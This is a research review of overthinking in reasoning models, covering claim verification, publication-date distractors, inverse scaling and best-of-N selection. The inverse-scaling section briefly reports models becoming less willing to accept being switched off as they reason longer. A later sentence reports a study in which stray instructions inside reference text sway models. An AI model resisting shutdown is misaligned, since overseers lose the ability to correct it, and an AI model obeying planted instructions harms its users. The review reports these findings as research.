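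Checking traces more often also reveals more harmful cases. In a separate set of 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues counted five harmful traces when they placed a checkpoint every 512 tokens and seven when they placed one every 256. Their main traces had at most eight checkpoints each, whereas Qwen3's AIME traces averaged more than 370 steps, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Problem difficulty seems to explain less of it. On OlympiadBench, the harmful rate was still only 3.8%, although the 1.5B model's final accuracy was 48.8%.

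### Running the rest of the trace again

A trace that moves from right to wrong might be an unlucky run. To find out whether continuing was a bad bet, researchers have to return to the checkpoint and let the model finish several more times. Zhou and colleagues compare two probabilities at that point:

expected gain from stopping = P(right if stopped now) − P(right if the model continues)

They took every trace from the 1.5B model that had reached a right answer by 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended, and went back to the first checkpoint where the answer was right. From each of these 379 starting points, the model finished the reasoning four more times. Stopping at the checkpoint would have been right every time, by construction, so the 96.4% accuracy after continuing was a loss of 3.6 points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2).

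The loss was concentrated in a few problems. All four new runs kept the right answer from 348 of the 379 points, but only 47.9% of new runs kept it from the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong. The model therefore seems to abandon a right answer repeatedly on some problems, which is better evidence of harmful overthinking than one bad trace.

These figures cover only traces that had already reached the right answer. A user doesn't know which traces these are, and stopping every trace early would also prevent further reasoning from correcting wrong answers.

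The study has too few harmful cases to support much more. Zhou and colleagues had planned to collect at least 30 from the 1.5B model. They found 10, turned to the 7B model as their plan required, and found 9. They then set aside part of the data to test whether a detector could spot the harmful traces in advance. That part contained two harmful traces per model, alongside 79 and 50 that stayed correct, and they had decided beforehand not to report the detector's main score if there were fewer than three harmful traces. The estimated gains from perfect stopping, 1.8 points on 110 traces and 2.5 points on 80, also amount to only two traces each.

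Neither study included claim verification. The losses were concentrated in a few problems, and an average over a whole benchmark could hide similar losses in claim verification. This is a reason to look at particular kinds of claim, such as those with two nearby dates.

### Does forcing change the answer?

A critic could object that the model gave the checkpoint answers only because the researchers interrupted it, told it that it was finished, and opened an answer box for it to fill. It may not have settled on an answer by then.

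Zhou and colleagues tested this on 160 interrupted traces by closing the reasoning section without requesting a final answer. In 69.4% of cases, the model gave no boxed answer within 220 tokens and tended to continue reasoning. In the remaining 49 or so, its answer and the forced answer were either both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. This agreement is reasonable, but it covers only the traces in which the model answered without being asked.

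Caldarella and colleagues tried a second wording on one model and one benchmark, and it ranked the questions similarly by how much reasoning they needed. The second wording begins "I got it now", so both wordings imply that the model has found the answer. If that suggestion affects the results, it could do so under both wordings, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

A forced answer can also depend heavily on the last few lines of the trace. At 90 points where the 1.5B model had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence containing a claim of an earlier error and a wrong answer. The model was right 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost the same as without the insertion (94.4%). A checkpoint placed just after an expression of doubt may therefore record a change of verdict that the model would soon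 have reversed.

The objection matters less if researchers want to know what would have happened had they stopped the model. Stopping a model in practice means forcing an answer, so the forced answer is the right thing to measure. But a forced answer is much weaker evidence that the model had reached a conclusion and later abandoned it.

In claim verification, forcing a model to answer early could also favour one label. If a model tends to answer "supported" when interrupted, supported claims that it rejects after full reasoning would look like correct verdicts lost to overthinking. The same bias would make longer reasoning look helpful on unsupported claims, so counting the changes in each direction would reveal it.

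### Labels assigned after the fact

A less demanding method is to read finished traces and mark the ones that contain too much reasoning. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) did this for six reasoning models on questions that require facts from several documents. Each model answered 240 questions, and the researchers kept 1,080 of the 1,440 responses after removing questions whose documents lacked the answer.

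On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three datasets, the share of answers marked as overthinking ranged from 36.7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 61.7% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B). These percentages fit a sample of 60 answers per model, so the lowest rate would be 22 answers and the highest 37. On HotpotQA, an easier dataset, the rates ranged from 12.0% to 41.3%.

A trace received the overthinking mark if it included inessential material from the relevant documents, such as background details or calculations that did not advance the answer. It also received the mark for repetition, such as checking the same person or relationship more than twice. A trace could meet either criterion even if the model had not reached the right answer earlier. A marked trace could therefore be verbose, show harmful overthinking, or record a failed search by a model that never found the answer.

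Yadav and colleagues nevertheless call overthinking "a systematic driver of reasoning collapse", because traces marked as overthinking so often ended in wrong answers. Their evidence shows only that the two occurred together. For example, a model that cannot find a fact may check the same name four times and then answer wrongly. Removing three of those checks would shorten the trace but would not supply the missing fact. The annotators also marked overthinking at the same stage as they judged the final answer, and someone who knows an answer is wrong may be quicker to call the steps before it unnecessary.

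One comparison in the study counts slightly against the idea that models often reason their way past a right answer. The researchers recorded whether a model consulted irrelevant documents before completing the necessary steps or only afterwards. Wrong answers were more common when the model consulted them before. Doing so afterwards is closer to harmful overthinking, since the model has already been through the evidence it needs. This comparison has the same limits as the others, because harder questions may lead models to consult more irrelevant documents early on.

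### When the benchmark's label is wrong

All of these tests compare the model's verdict with a label, and the label may be wrong. Suppose a benchmark marks a claim as supported, but a careful reader would find one unsupported detail. If a model first accepts the claim, then notices the detail and rejects the claim, its verdict has improved, but a checkpoint study would count the change as harmful overthinking.

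Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 examples from 14 claim-verification datasets, including WiCE. Four language models judged every example. The researchers kept those where at least one model disagreed with the label, then used three further model-based checks to select the cases where the disagreeing model's reasoning looked complete, coherent and faithful. People read the remaining 344 and found that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous and only 68 were clear errors by the model.

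The annotators judged that 6.7% of the examples had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. The real figures may be higher, because nobody read the examples on which all four models agreed with the label. They could also be lower, because the annotators judged each case by reading a model's argument for the opposite verdict, which may have persuaded them. In the first round, the two annotators assigned to each example agreed on its classification only 52.4% of the time.

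Of the 100 WiCE examples in the audit, 10 were ambiguous. Across all the datasets, the corrections changed more labels from unsupported to supported than the reverse. The number of claims labeled supported rose from 872 to 897, even after the researchers had removed the ambiguous examples. Some verdicts that benchmarks count as false acceptances are therefore correct.

Labelling errors on this scale matter a great deal when the effect is small. Suppose that 67 of 1,000 claims are mislabelled and that harmful overthinking occurs in 30 of the others. If longer reasoning also moves a model from the official label to the true verdict on 15 of the mislabelled claims, a researcher will count 45 harmful cases, a third of them spurious. To correct for this, people should judge the suspect claims again without seeing the official label or the model's trace. The suspect claims should be mixed with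 a random selection of the others so that the judges cannot guess which ones are in dispute.

### An experiment on the publication date

The remaining test, changing one detail, suits the publication-date error because a date is easy to edit. None of the studies above included it, so this is a proposal. For example, an article stating that Harwick Council closed the footbridge on 14 March 2023 could have a publication date of 14 March in one version and 15 March in the other. The publication date is irrelevant to the answer because the text gives the full date of the closure. The test would have to exclude articles that say only "on Tuesday" or "yesterday", because editing their publication date would also change when the event happened.

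Each version goes with two claims, one true and one false.

| | Published 14 March | Published 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| "Closed on 14 March" (supported) | Both dates fit the claim | Confusing the dates produces a false rejection |
| "Closed on 15 March" (not supported) | Neither date fits the claim | Confusing the dates produces a false acceptance |

Testing a false claim as well as a true one shows whether the model confused the dates or became stricter in general. A stricter model would reject more claims of both kinds. A model that confused the dates would reject the true claim and accept the false one, but only in the version dated 15 March.

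The model would then judge every combination at several budgets, for instance with no reasoning, with 500 tokens, with 2,000 and with no limit. At each budget,

date effect = false rejections with the later date − false rejections with the matching date,

with both terms as percentages of the supported claims. The corresponding figure for the false claim uses false acceptances. If the date effect is already large without reasoning and stays the same as the budget grows, the date misleads the model but long reasoning is not to blame. Fang and colleagues found an influence of that kind when models ranked passages without reasoning. If the effect grows with the budget, the extra reasoning has made the error more likely. If it shrinks, reasoning helps the model to sort the dates out.

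Both versions contain the same article and claim, so the difficulty of the text cannot explain a difference in the model's answers. The researcher fixes the correct label when building the example, which removes most disputes about it. A general tendency to answer "supported" under pressure would affect both versions and largely cancel out when they are compared.

The experiment would need many articles. Suppose the later date turns 5% of right verdicts into false rejections, while random variation between runs moves 2% the other way. Researchers would need about 600 supported claims for the usual 80% chance of detecting that three-point difference at one budget. They would need about 950 to show that the effect is absent without reasoning and appears only at the larger budget. WiCE's 111 supported test claims would not be enough, and few of those will depend on a date. Researchers could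 instead edit news reports of minor local events, which a model is unlikely to remember from training, and keep them at full length so that the model has something to reason about.

Comparing reasoning budgets would show whether more reasoning makes the error more common, but not which part of the reasoning causes it. To find that part, researchers could take the traces that ended in a false rejection and have the model finish each one ten more times from just before the first mention of the publication date, and ten more times from just after the passage about the date. If the model usually accepts the claim from the earlier point and usually rejects it from the later one, that passage changed the verdict. The passage might be only two sentences long, so a limit on the total length of the reasoning could easily leave it in place.

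## How irrelevant details gain weight during reasoning

A two-sentence passage about a date could change a verdict because the model reasons from its own earlier text. On this account, the model first mentions an irrelevant detail, which then appears in both the document and the trace. A later step refers back to that mention, and eventually the model treats the detail as something its answer has to explain. In the Harwick example, "The article is dated 15 March" might become "The conflict with 15 March remains unresolved", although the document contains no conflict.

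Researchers have found that wrong answers mention irrelevant details, or distractors, more often than right answers do, and that longer reasoning makes distractors more harmful on some tasks. Mentioning a distractor may itself give it extra weight, but this is still a conjecture.

### Counting two games

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that show inverse scaling, where accuracy falls as models reason longer. They tested three of Anthropic's Claude models, three of OpenAI's o-series models and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B).

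The simplest task is a counting question whose answer is always 2. The prompt names two items, adds one to five distractors and asks for the total. In one of the 2,500 versions with mathematical distractors, the user has a board game and a video game, with a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability that they came from particular friends. Another friend thinks the total is highly unlikely to exceed 38 and highly likely to be divisible by 2.

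With its reasoning mode off, Claude Opus 4 wrote a few lines of working in its reply and answered 2. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached 2 early on and wrote that the problem was simpler than it had been making it. Then it returned to the percentages, took their precision as a hint, and searched for a related even number below 38, finding 13 × 2 = 26. It considered two games once more before answering 26, giving as one reason that this "uses the 13 from the 13% probability".

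The right answer appears in the trace before the wrong one, so this looks like harmful overthinking, though Gema and colleagues did not test for it by forcing answers at checkpoints. The distractors also have a slight bearing on the question, since owning a board game and a video game does not rule out owning others, and a friend's guess about the total implies some doubt about it. A person might pause over these details too, but would be unlikely to multiply 13 by 2.

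When Gema and colleagues told models to use all of a set reasoning budget, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. That instruction could push a model to invent complications, but the Claude models also became less accurate under another prompt, which told them they could stop early. The researchers also let models choose how long to reason, then ranked five answers to each question from shortest to longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 scored about 70% with its shortest answers and 30% with its longest, although an early mistake may have caused the extra length.

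The topic of the distractors made a large difference. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy fell by at most two points, even though some of the remarks suggested a wrong total. Three of the models also showed no decline on GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. Their traces on these problems stayed under 1,000 tokens, which may have been too short for the irrelevant details to mislead them.

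### Predicting a student's grade

The second task is closer to the publication-date error because its distractors are plausible evidence. Gema and colleagues gave the models real survey records of students' daily habits and asked them to predict each student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grade. Sleep and stress were much less informative.

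One student had a grade of 7.3. Claude Opus 4's prediction got worse with each increase in the budget.

| Reasoning budget | Predicted grade | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| 1,024 tokens | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| 16,384 tokens | 5 | 2.3 |

The student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and spent 9.0 on physical activity. In both reasoning traces, the model focused on the nine hours of activity and inferred that the student was exhausted. In the longer trace, it called physical activity "the primary barrier to academic success".

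In both traces, the model also added up the student's activities and got exactly 24 hours. The other records that Gema and colleagues print also total 24 hours, so "physical activity" may just be the time left over after the other activities are counted. If so, the nine-hour figure reveals little about how much the student exercised. The model had calculated the total but still treated the figure as time spent exercising. A model can make a similar mistake with a publication date, reading it correctly but misidentifying what it refers to.

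To see whether this happened in general, the researchers correlated each habit with Opus 4's predictions at each budget. As the budget grew, the predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely. These correlations are the study's most direct measure of details gaining weight because they track how far each detail moved the answers, but they don't show how the trace produced the shift.

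Not every model got worse. With set reasoning budgets, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 declined most clearly, while Qwen3-32B improved. When the models chose how long to reason, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly declined.

Worked examples largely removed the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model's predictions improved, and longer reasoning no longer made them worse except in o3-mini. Opus 4's predictions tracked study hours closely at every reasoning budget. The traces suggest that the examples helped because the models looked for the most similar student among them and started from that student's grade.

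The method depends on having the right examples. Gema and colleagues built an artificial version of the data in which students who studied more had higher grades overall but lower grades within each subgroup. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 of a grade point with examples from the student's own subgroup, and 1.2 to 1.5 with examples from a different one. Longer reasoning did not reduce the larger error. Worked examples for claim verification could fail in the same way. If the publication date never mattered in the examples, the model might learn to ignore it and then misjudge an article that says only "on Tuesday".

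### Differences between models and tasks

The table gives the change as reasoning grew longer. The grades row refers to prompts without worked examples.

| Task and set-up | Claude models | OpenAI o-series | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, maths distractors, set budgets | Worse | Near perfect throughout, or better | Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B better, then level; DeepSeek R1 erratic |
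| Counting, maths distractors, own length | Worse | o3 and o3-mini near perfect; o4-mini worse with several distractors | All worse, DeepSeek R1 most |
| Counting, Python code as distractors, set budgets | Worse | Mostly better, but from a lower level | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 steady; Qwen3-32B unclear |
| Grades, set budgets | Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 worse; Sonnet 4 erratic | o3-mini worse; others little changed | Qwen3-32B better; DeepSeek R1 worse; QwQ-32B erratic |
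| Logic puzzles, own length | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Gema and colleagues describe five failure modes. In one, irrelevant numbers distract Claude models, and in another, models shift from relying on study hours to relying on less informative habits.

The o-series models mostly resisted distractors but were misled by familiar wording. One question resembles the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, because it includes the chance that two people "in a room" share a birthday. The task is only to say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. Adding distractors raised accuracy here, most of all for o3, presumably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

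A fourth failure was loss of focus in logic puzzles with dozens of clues. When no reasoning budget was set, all nine models did worse in their longer attempts, which contained more second-guessing and aimless testing of possibilities. But when budgets were set, most models improved with longer reasoning or showed no clear trend. This difference suggests that attempts often ran long because they were already going badly.

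The fifth failure involves a question about whether the models minded being switched off. They chose between accepting it and objecting, and the question had no distractors and no right answer. With longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 went from accepting it 60% of the time to 47%, while o3 went from 72% to 76%.

### Distractors that resemble the question

Documents in claim verification are longer and messier than a counting question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets, which cover document search, reasoning, social bias and other behaviour, and the use of software tools. Seven reasoning models answered each question without distractors and with each of three kinds:

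- random documents;
- random conversations between other users and a chatbot;
- "hard negatives", texts that resemble the question in subject and style but leave its answer unchanged.

The document-search datasets came with their own hard negatives, which served as distractors. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the other distractors, and a language model then checked that these neither changed nor revealed the answer. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens.

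The scores below are ordinary averages over the eleven datasets, in per cent, for four of the models.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random conversations | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

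Lee and colleagues report larger losses, up to 80.6% for the last model, because they use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. That model scored 0.8% on a customer-service task with hard negatives. Its ordinary average still fell by about 45%.

MuSiQue, which requires a model to combine facts from several documents, is the closest of the eleven datasets to claim verification. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 87.3% on it without distractors, 85.0% with random documents, and 37.4% with hard negatives, which are irrelevant documents that resemble the evidence.

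Lee and colleagues tested the effect of length by ranking five answers to each question from shortest to longest, as Gema and colleagues had done. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on a set of logic problems, but more accurate on MuSiQue and on customer service tasks for a shop. With hard negatives as distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all of these benchmarks and for every model tested. Early confusion could again explain the extra length. Even so, a benefit of longer reasoning measured on documents without distractors may disappear when distractors are present.

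Models reasoned longer and answered less accurately when distractors were more similar to the question. They did not reason longer when distractors were longer, so the extra reasoning was not simply due to having more to read. However, the researchers pooled all three kinds of distractor when they grouped question-distractor pairs by similarity. The most similar groups probably contained most of the hard negatives, which may differ from random text in ways other than similarity.

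### Whether the mention does the damage

Lee and colleagues examined attention, the weights that govern how much each earlier token contributes to the next. They ran a small Qwen3 model with four billion parameters on Gema and colleagues' counting questions. The model gave far more strong attention to the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

This fits the idea that the distractors misled the model, but heavy attention to them could also result from confusion with another cause. If the proposed mechanism is right, the model should, more specifically, come to rely on its own earlier mentions of a distractor. Testing that would require measuring attention to those mentions separately from attention to the original text, and Lee and colleagues report no such comparison.

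Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant material to 506 images and searched the models' outputs for references to it. GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. Nearly 60 wrong answers mentioned it, but GPT-5 gave only about 18 more wrong answers than it had on the clean images, so many of those answers would probably have been wrong anyway.

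Sun and colleagues also compared models trained for reasoning with the models they were built from. Distractors lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 6.3 points and the scores of five reasoning versions of it by 8.1 to 12.8. In the newer Qwen3-VL, the loss was 1.2 points without reasoning training and 4.0 with it. Blurring and other damage to the images produced no consistent gap, so the reasoning versions seem especially vulnerable to irrelevant content. But the extra training changed more than the length of the output, and the researchers did not vary length within a model.

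A distractor can mislead a model even when it writes no reasoning trace. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the red herring lowered scores by similar amounts, about 11 to 14 points, in models with and without a reasoning mode, so reasoning neither reduced nor increased its effect. Publication dates likewise swayed models that only ranked passages.

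When Zhou and colleagues planted errors in a model's trace, the model usually recovered if it could keep reasoning. This is evidence against the simplest version of the mechanism, in which anything written into a trace gains weight. But a claim of an earlier error is easier to check than a vague suspicion about a date, so models may handle the two differently.

A direct test would be to take traces that led to a wrong verdict, delete the sentences that mention the distractor, and let the model continue from the edited trace. The control would be to delete equally long passages about other things. If accuracy recovered only when the sentences about the distractor were deleted, the text of the trace would be part of the cause of the error.

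### Filtering the input and training the model

Removing irrelevant text before it misleads a model can be difficult. Lee and colleagues tested three systems that use a language model to rewrite the prompt or organise material for it, and none improved accuracy by much. The systems left some distractors in place and sometimes discarded information the task needed.

A publication date is hard to filter out because a model may need it to work out which Tuesday an article refers to. The filter has to identify what the date is for, which is the step the verifier was getting wrong. The filter could replace "on Tuesday" with the full date before removing the publication date, but if it chose the wrong Tuesday, the verifier could not detect the error.

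Lee and colleagues also tried a prompt designed for finding evidence in long inputs, and three kinds of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The other two used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. One rewarded only the final answer, and the other added a "rationale-aware reward" when the model copied or paraphrased the helpful passage in a marked part of its reasoning. These are the harmonic mean scores with hard negatives.

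| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the helpful passage | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Most of the gain in the two smaller models came from rewarding the answer, while the reward for the passage added about two points in each. During training with the passage reward, the share of traces that went wrong because of a distractor fell and the rewards for correct answers rose, which is consistent with better selection of evidence improving the answers. The 55.4% gain that Lee and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B with random documents seems to be a mistake, since the eleven scores behind it imply about 25%.

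The training and test distractors came from different sources, but the researchers used the same procedure to produce the hard negatives for both. It is therefore unclear how well the training would work on details that occur naturally in an article. The reward also teaches a model to find the helpful passage, but in the publication-date error, the model may have found the passage and still compared the wrong date.

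### Evidence from newer models

Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025. None of the 2026 studies in this report repeats their counting and grades experiments on the strongest current models at several reasoning budgets, and the closest comparisons give mixed results.

A model's size seems to affect how it handles irrelevant details. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) placed stray instructions inside reference text that a model was supposed to treat only as information. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring these instructions, but it helped larger models. In *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests counting in images, a larger Qwen3.5 model made fewer mistakes than a smaller one, but a greater share of its mistakes came from following the decoy. Distraction may therefore be rarer in better models but account for a larger share of their remaining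 errors.

More reasoning still lowers accuracy in some recent models. *CaveBench* (2026) gave an OpenAI Sol model and a Google Gemini model 200 six-step questions about images of physical experiments. Increasing reasoning effort from low to high raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *CaveBench* suggests that greater effort may draw attention to more details without ensuring that the model interprets them correctly. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiment did not test it by adding or removing details.

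The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the type of question. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), an instruction to reason at greater length lowered scores by 17.3 points on questions with uncertain answers but did not lower them on matched questions with definite answers. If that holds for claim verification, the risk would be greatest where the verdict depends on interpretation, such as whether a ribbon-cutting counts as an opening. But the clearest evidence came from three Qwen models. The results for the two frontier models were individually inconclusive, and a small Microsoft model showed the reverse.

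Irrelevant details are often harmless when they are purely formal. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen open-weight models a four-step chain of if-then rules mixed with up to 128 irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell in only some models, and only when there were many irrelevant rules. The irrelevant rules used nonsense names that never appeared in the chain, so a model could discard them by comparing names.

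### A publication date as a distractor

A publication date is harder to discard because it has the same form as the date in the claim and often falls within a day or two of it. *DAGGER* (2026) tested a similar confusion in maths problems by adding quantities that belonged to someone other than the person in the question. These did more harm than other distractors, with error rates from 46% to 94%. Similarly, a publication date belongs to the article rather than the event in the claim. But models built for reasoning did much better in *DAGGER* than ordinary models told to work step by step, so reasoning may also help models distinguish the two dates.

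The experiments also define a distractor as something that cannot affect the answer. A publication date sometimes does affect the answer, so a model has to consider it, and mentioning it in the trace is not evidence of a mistake. The grades task is a better analogy because sleep is reasonable to consider, and the error is giving it too much weight.

Such an error may matter more in claim verification. In the grades task, giving sleep slightly too much weight shifts the prediction only slightly, whereas in WiCE one imagined conflict between dates can reverse the verdict. Imagined conflicts would produce more false rejections than false acceptances, but none of these experiments used verdict labels, so they cannot confirm this.

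Gema and colleagues tested nine models, including Qwen3-32B, the one that rejected the WiCE claim. On the counting task with mathematical distractors, Qwen3-32B improved with a small reasoning budget and then levelled off. When the length was left to the model on the same task, its longer answers were less accurate. On the grades task, where the misleading details most resemble a publication date, a larger budget improved its predictions.

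## How a model abandons a correct reading of the evidence

A model can also misread a detail that supports the claim. Suppose a claim gives a sum of money in one currency and a document gives the equivalent amount in another. A model that has already found the claim supported may mistake the different figures for a contradiction and change its verdict.

*Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham et al., 2025) calls this failure reasoning drift. Its main example comes from QuanTemp, the collection of fact-checked claims about quantities and times. The claim is that Kenyans abroad sent home a record total of over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gives the same figure, and another puts the 2021 total at $3,718 million. The correct label is "true", but the model answered "conflicting" because the sources gave "conflicting information about the exact amount".

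The sources do not conflict. In *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Chungkham (2025) converts the dollar figure at the 2021 exchange rate and gets about 408 billion shillings.

Another example is the claim that the US Republican Party's 1956 platform supported equal pay, the minimum wage, asylum for refugees and union protections. One source lists all four among the platform's pledges, and another quotes the party's 1928 platform on wages. The model accepted that the evidence supported many of the points but objected that "some quotes are from earlier years" and again answered "conflicting". This resembles the publication-date error, because the model treated a difference in dates as a conflict, although a party can support a minimum wage in both 1928 and 1956.

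The clearest case concerns Egas Moniz, the Portuguese neurologist who invented the lobotomy and won a Nobel Prize in 1949. According to the source, he had earlier been disappointed not to win for different work. The model listed both facts in the right order but then labeled them a discrepancy.

In a fourth example, Joe Biden claimed that 100 million Americans have pre-existing medical conditions, and the estimates in the evidence range from 61 to 135 million. The model wrote that the figure fell within the range but was "not universally accepted". Its caution is easier to defend here because, according to the source, Biden would need more detail to support so definite a number.

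All four claims are true, but the model labelled them "conflicting". QuanTemp uses that label for claims that are partly true or lack context, so it fits when a model finds support for a claim and then becomes less certain of that support. In a dataset with only two labels, the same uncertainty would probably lead the model to reject a true claim.

### Did the model have the right reading first?

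Chungkham and colleagues define reasoning drift as backtracking from an accurate line of reasoning after misinterpreting varied information. They expect it more often when a claim has several parts. Because drift can happen in a trace of any length, they distinguish it from the overthinking seen on simple questions, where a model elaborates on the obvious. But the two overlap. A model that reaches the right verdict and then drifts to the wrong one shows harmful overthinking, even if the whole trace is three sentences long.

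Showing that the model abandoned a correct reading would take a checkpoint test like the one Caldarella and colleagues ran, which the drift study did not include. The printed examples are weak evidence of backtracking, because the prompt asked for the label first and the justification second. A model that followed that format chose "conflicting" before it wrote about dollars, so the explanation cannot have led it away from a correct reading. The paper prints the remittance reasoning above the verdict, but the thesis prints the same answer with the verdict first.

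The prompt also told the models to reason step by step before classifying the claim, so some answers may not have followed the format. Chungkham explicitly assumes that the written justification reflects how the model decided.

### The 34% estimate

To measure how common drift is, Chungkham and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label whether the reasoning drifted on each claim in a stratified sample of 100 QuanTemp claims. Two graduate volunteers independently marked whether each label was correct, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.74. Only 69% of the labels were correct. After correcting the errors, the researchers estimated that drift affected about 34% of claims.

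With 100 claims, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 25% to 44%. A bigger problem is that the study used three different descriptions of drift, so it is unclear what the figure counts. The formal definition requires a model to backtrack from accurate reasoning. The volunteers' guidelines require only that it "overfits to an aspect of the claim" that is not central. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini also includes being too strict about numbers "that could be interpreted more leniently". A model that was too strict from the start would fit this last description without ever having read the evidence correctly.

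The researchers also prompted GPT-4o-mini with a different question from the one in the paper's main text. They gave it the correct verdict and two pieces of reasoning, one of them chosen by their remedy, and asked whether the chosen one reduced drift. It was to answer 0 if both drifted equally. The labels may therefore have missed claims on which the remedy failed, unless the volunteers caught them. The estimate suggests that misplaced strictness is common on this dataset, but it does not measure how often models abandon correct readings.

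The reasoning came from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Neither is a reasoning model, and they reasoned in a few sentences because the prompt told them to and gave worked examples. The one reasoning model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, served only as a baseline for accuracy. Drift therefore does not seem to need long reasoning, but the study cannot show whether long reasoning makes it more or less likely.

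Smink's (2026) thesis, *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, examines small reasoning models on QuanTemp and counts a related mistake, the scoping error. In a scoping error, a model ties a number to the wrong unit, period, population or source, for example by taking an article's publication date for the date of an event. Human readers found scoping errors in 44.7% of the fact-checking traces and judged that 35.3% of those errors contributed to a wrong answer. Multiplying the two gives about 16% of traces. These errors could plausibly trigger drift, but the count does not show how often the models had first got the number right.

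### Choosing among ten attempts

Chungkham and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't alter the individual lines of reasoning. In this method, known as best-of-N selection, the model makes several attempts at the same claim, and a second, smaller model picks one. The paper calls the second model a verifier, but "scorer" avoids confusion with the model that judges the claim.

1. Llama-3.1 8B judges 3,500 training claims ten times each, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. The researchers remove duplicates.
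2. They mark an attempt 1 if its verdict matches the fact-checkers' label and 0 if it does not. This gives 12,975 training examples, of which 4,090 are correct.
3. They train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the mark from the claim, the reasoning and the verdict.
4. For a new claim, the judging model again makes ten attempts, and the scorer rates each one.
5. The verdict of the highest-rated attempt becomes the final answer.

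For an attempt with mark *y* and score *s* (between 0 and 1), training minimises

loss = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)],

which penalises a low score for a correct attempt and a high score for a wrong one. The mark depends only on the verdict, so an attempt that reaches the right label through bad reasoning still counts as a good example. The scorer also never receives the evidence. It can learn what successful reasoning tends to look like, but it cannot check whether a source really contains the figure that the reasoning attributes to it.

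An adaptive version uses the ten attempts only on claims that seem complex and gives the rest a single attempt, which made the process 1.8 times as fast. To sort the claims, the researchers compare a language model's internal representation of each one with its representations of training claims that did and did not need to be split into questions.

The study measures accuracy with F1, which combines two rates for each label. Precision is the share of claims given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of claims deserving the label that receive it:

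F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the 474 true claims in QuanTemp's test set count as much in total as the 1,423 false ones. The results are percentages.

| Model and method | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, one attempt | 33.5 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 44.8 |
| Majority vote of ten | 34.9 | 68.6 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
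| Best of ten | 44.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| Best of ten, adaptive | 44.3 | 73.5 | 43.9 | 53.9 |
| Perfect choice among ten | 63.9 | 85.1 | 69.6 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one attempt | 40.7 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 47.3 |
| Majority vote of ten | 29.7 | 63.2 | 42.3 | 45.1 |
| Best of ten | 26.3 | 74.8 | 46.5 | 49.2 |
| Best of ten, adaptive | 36.2 | 72.6 | 44.2 | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice among ten | 45.3 | 85.4 | 67.2 | 66.0 |

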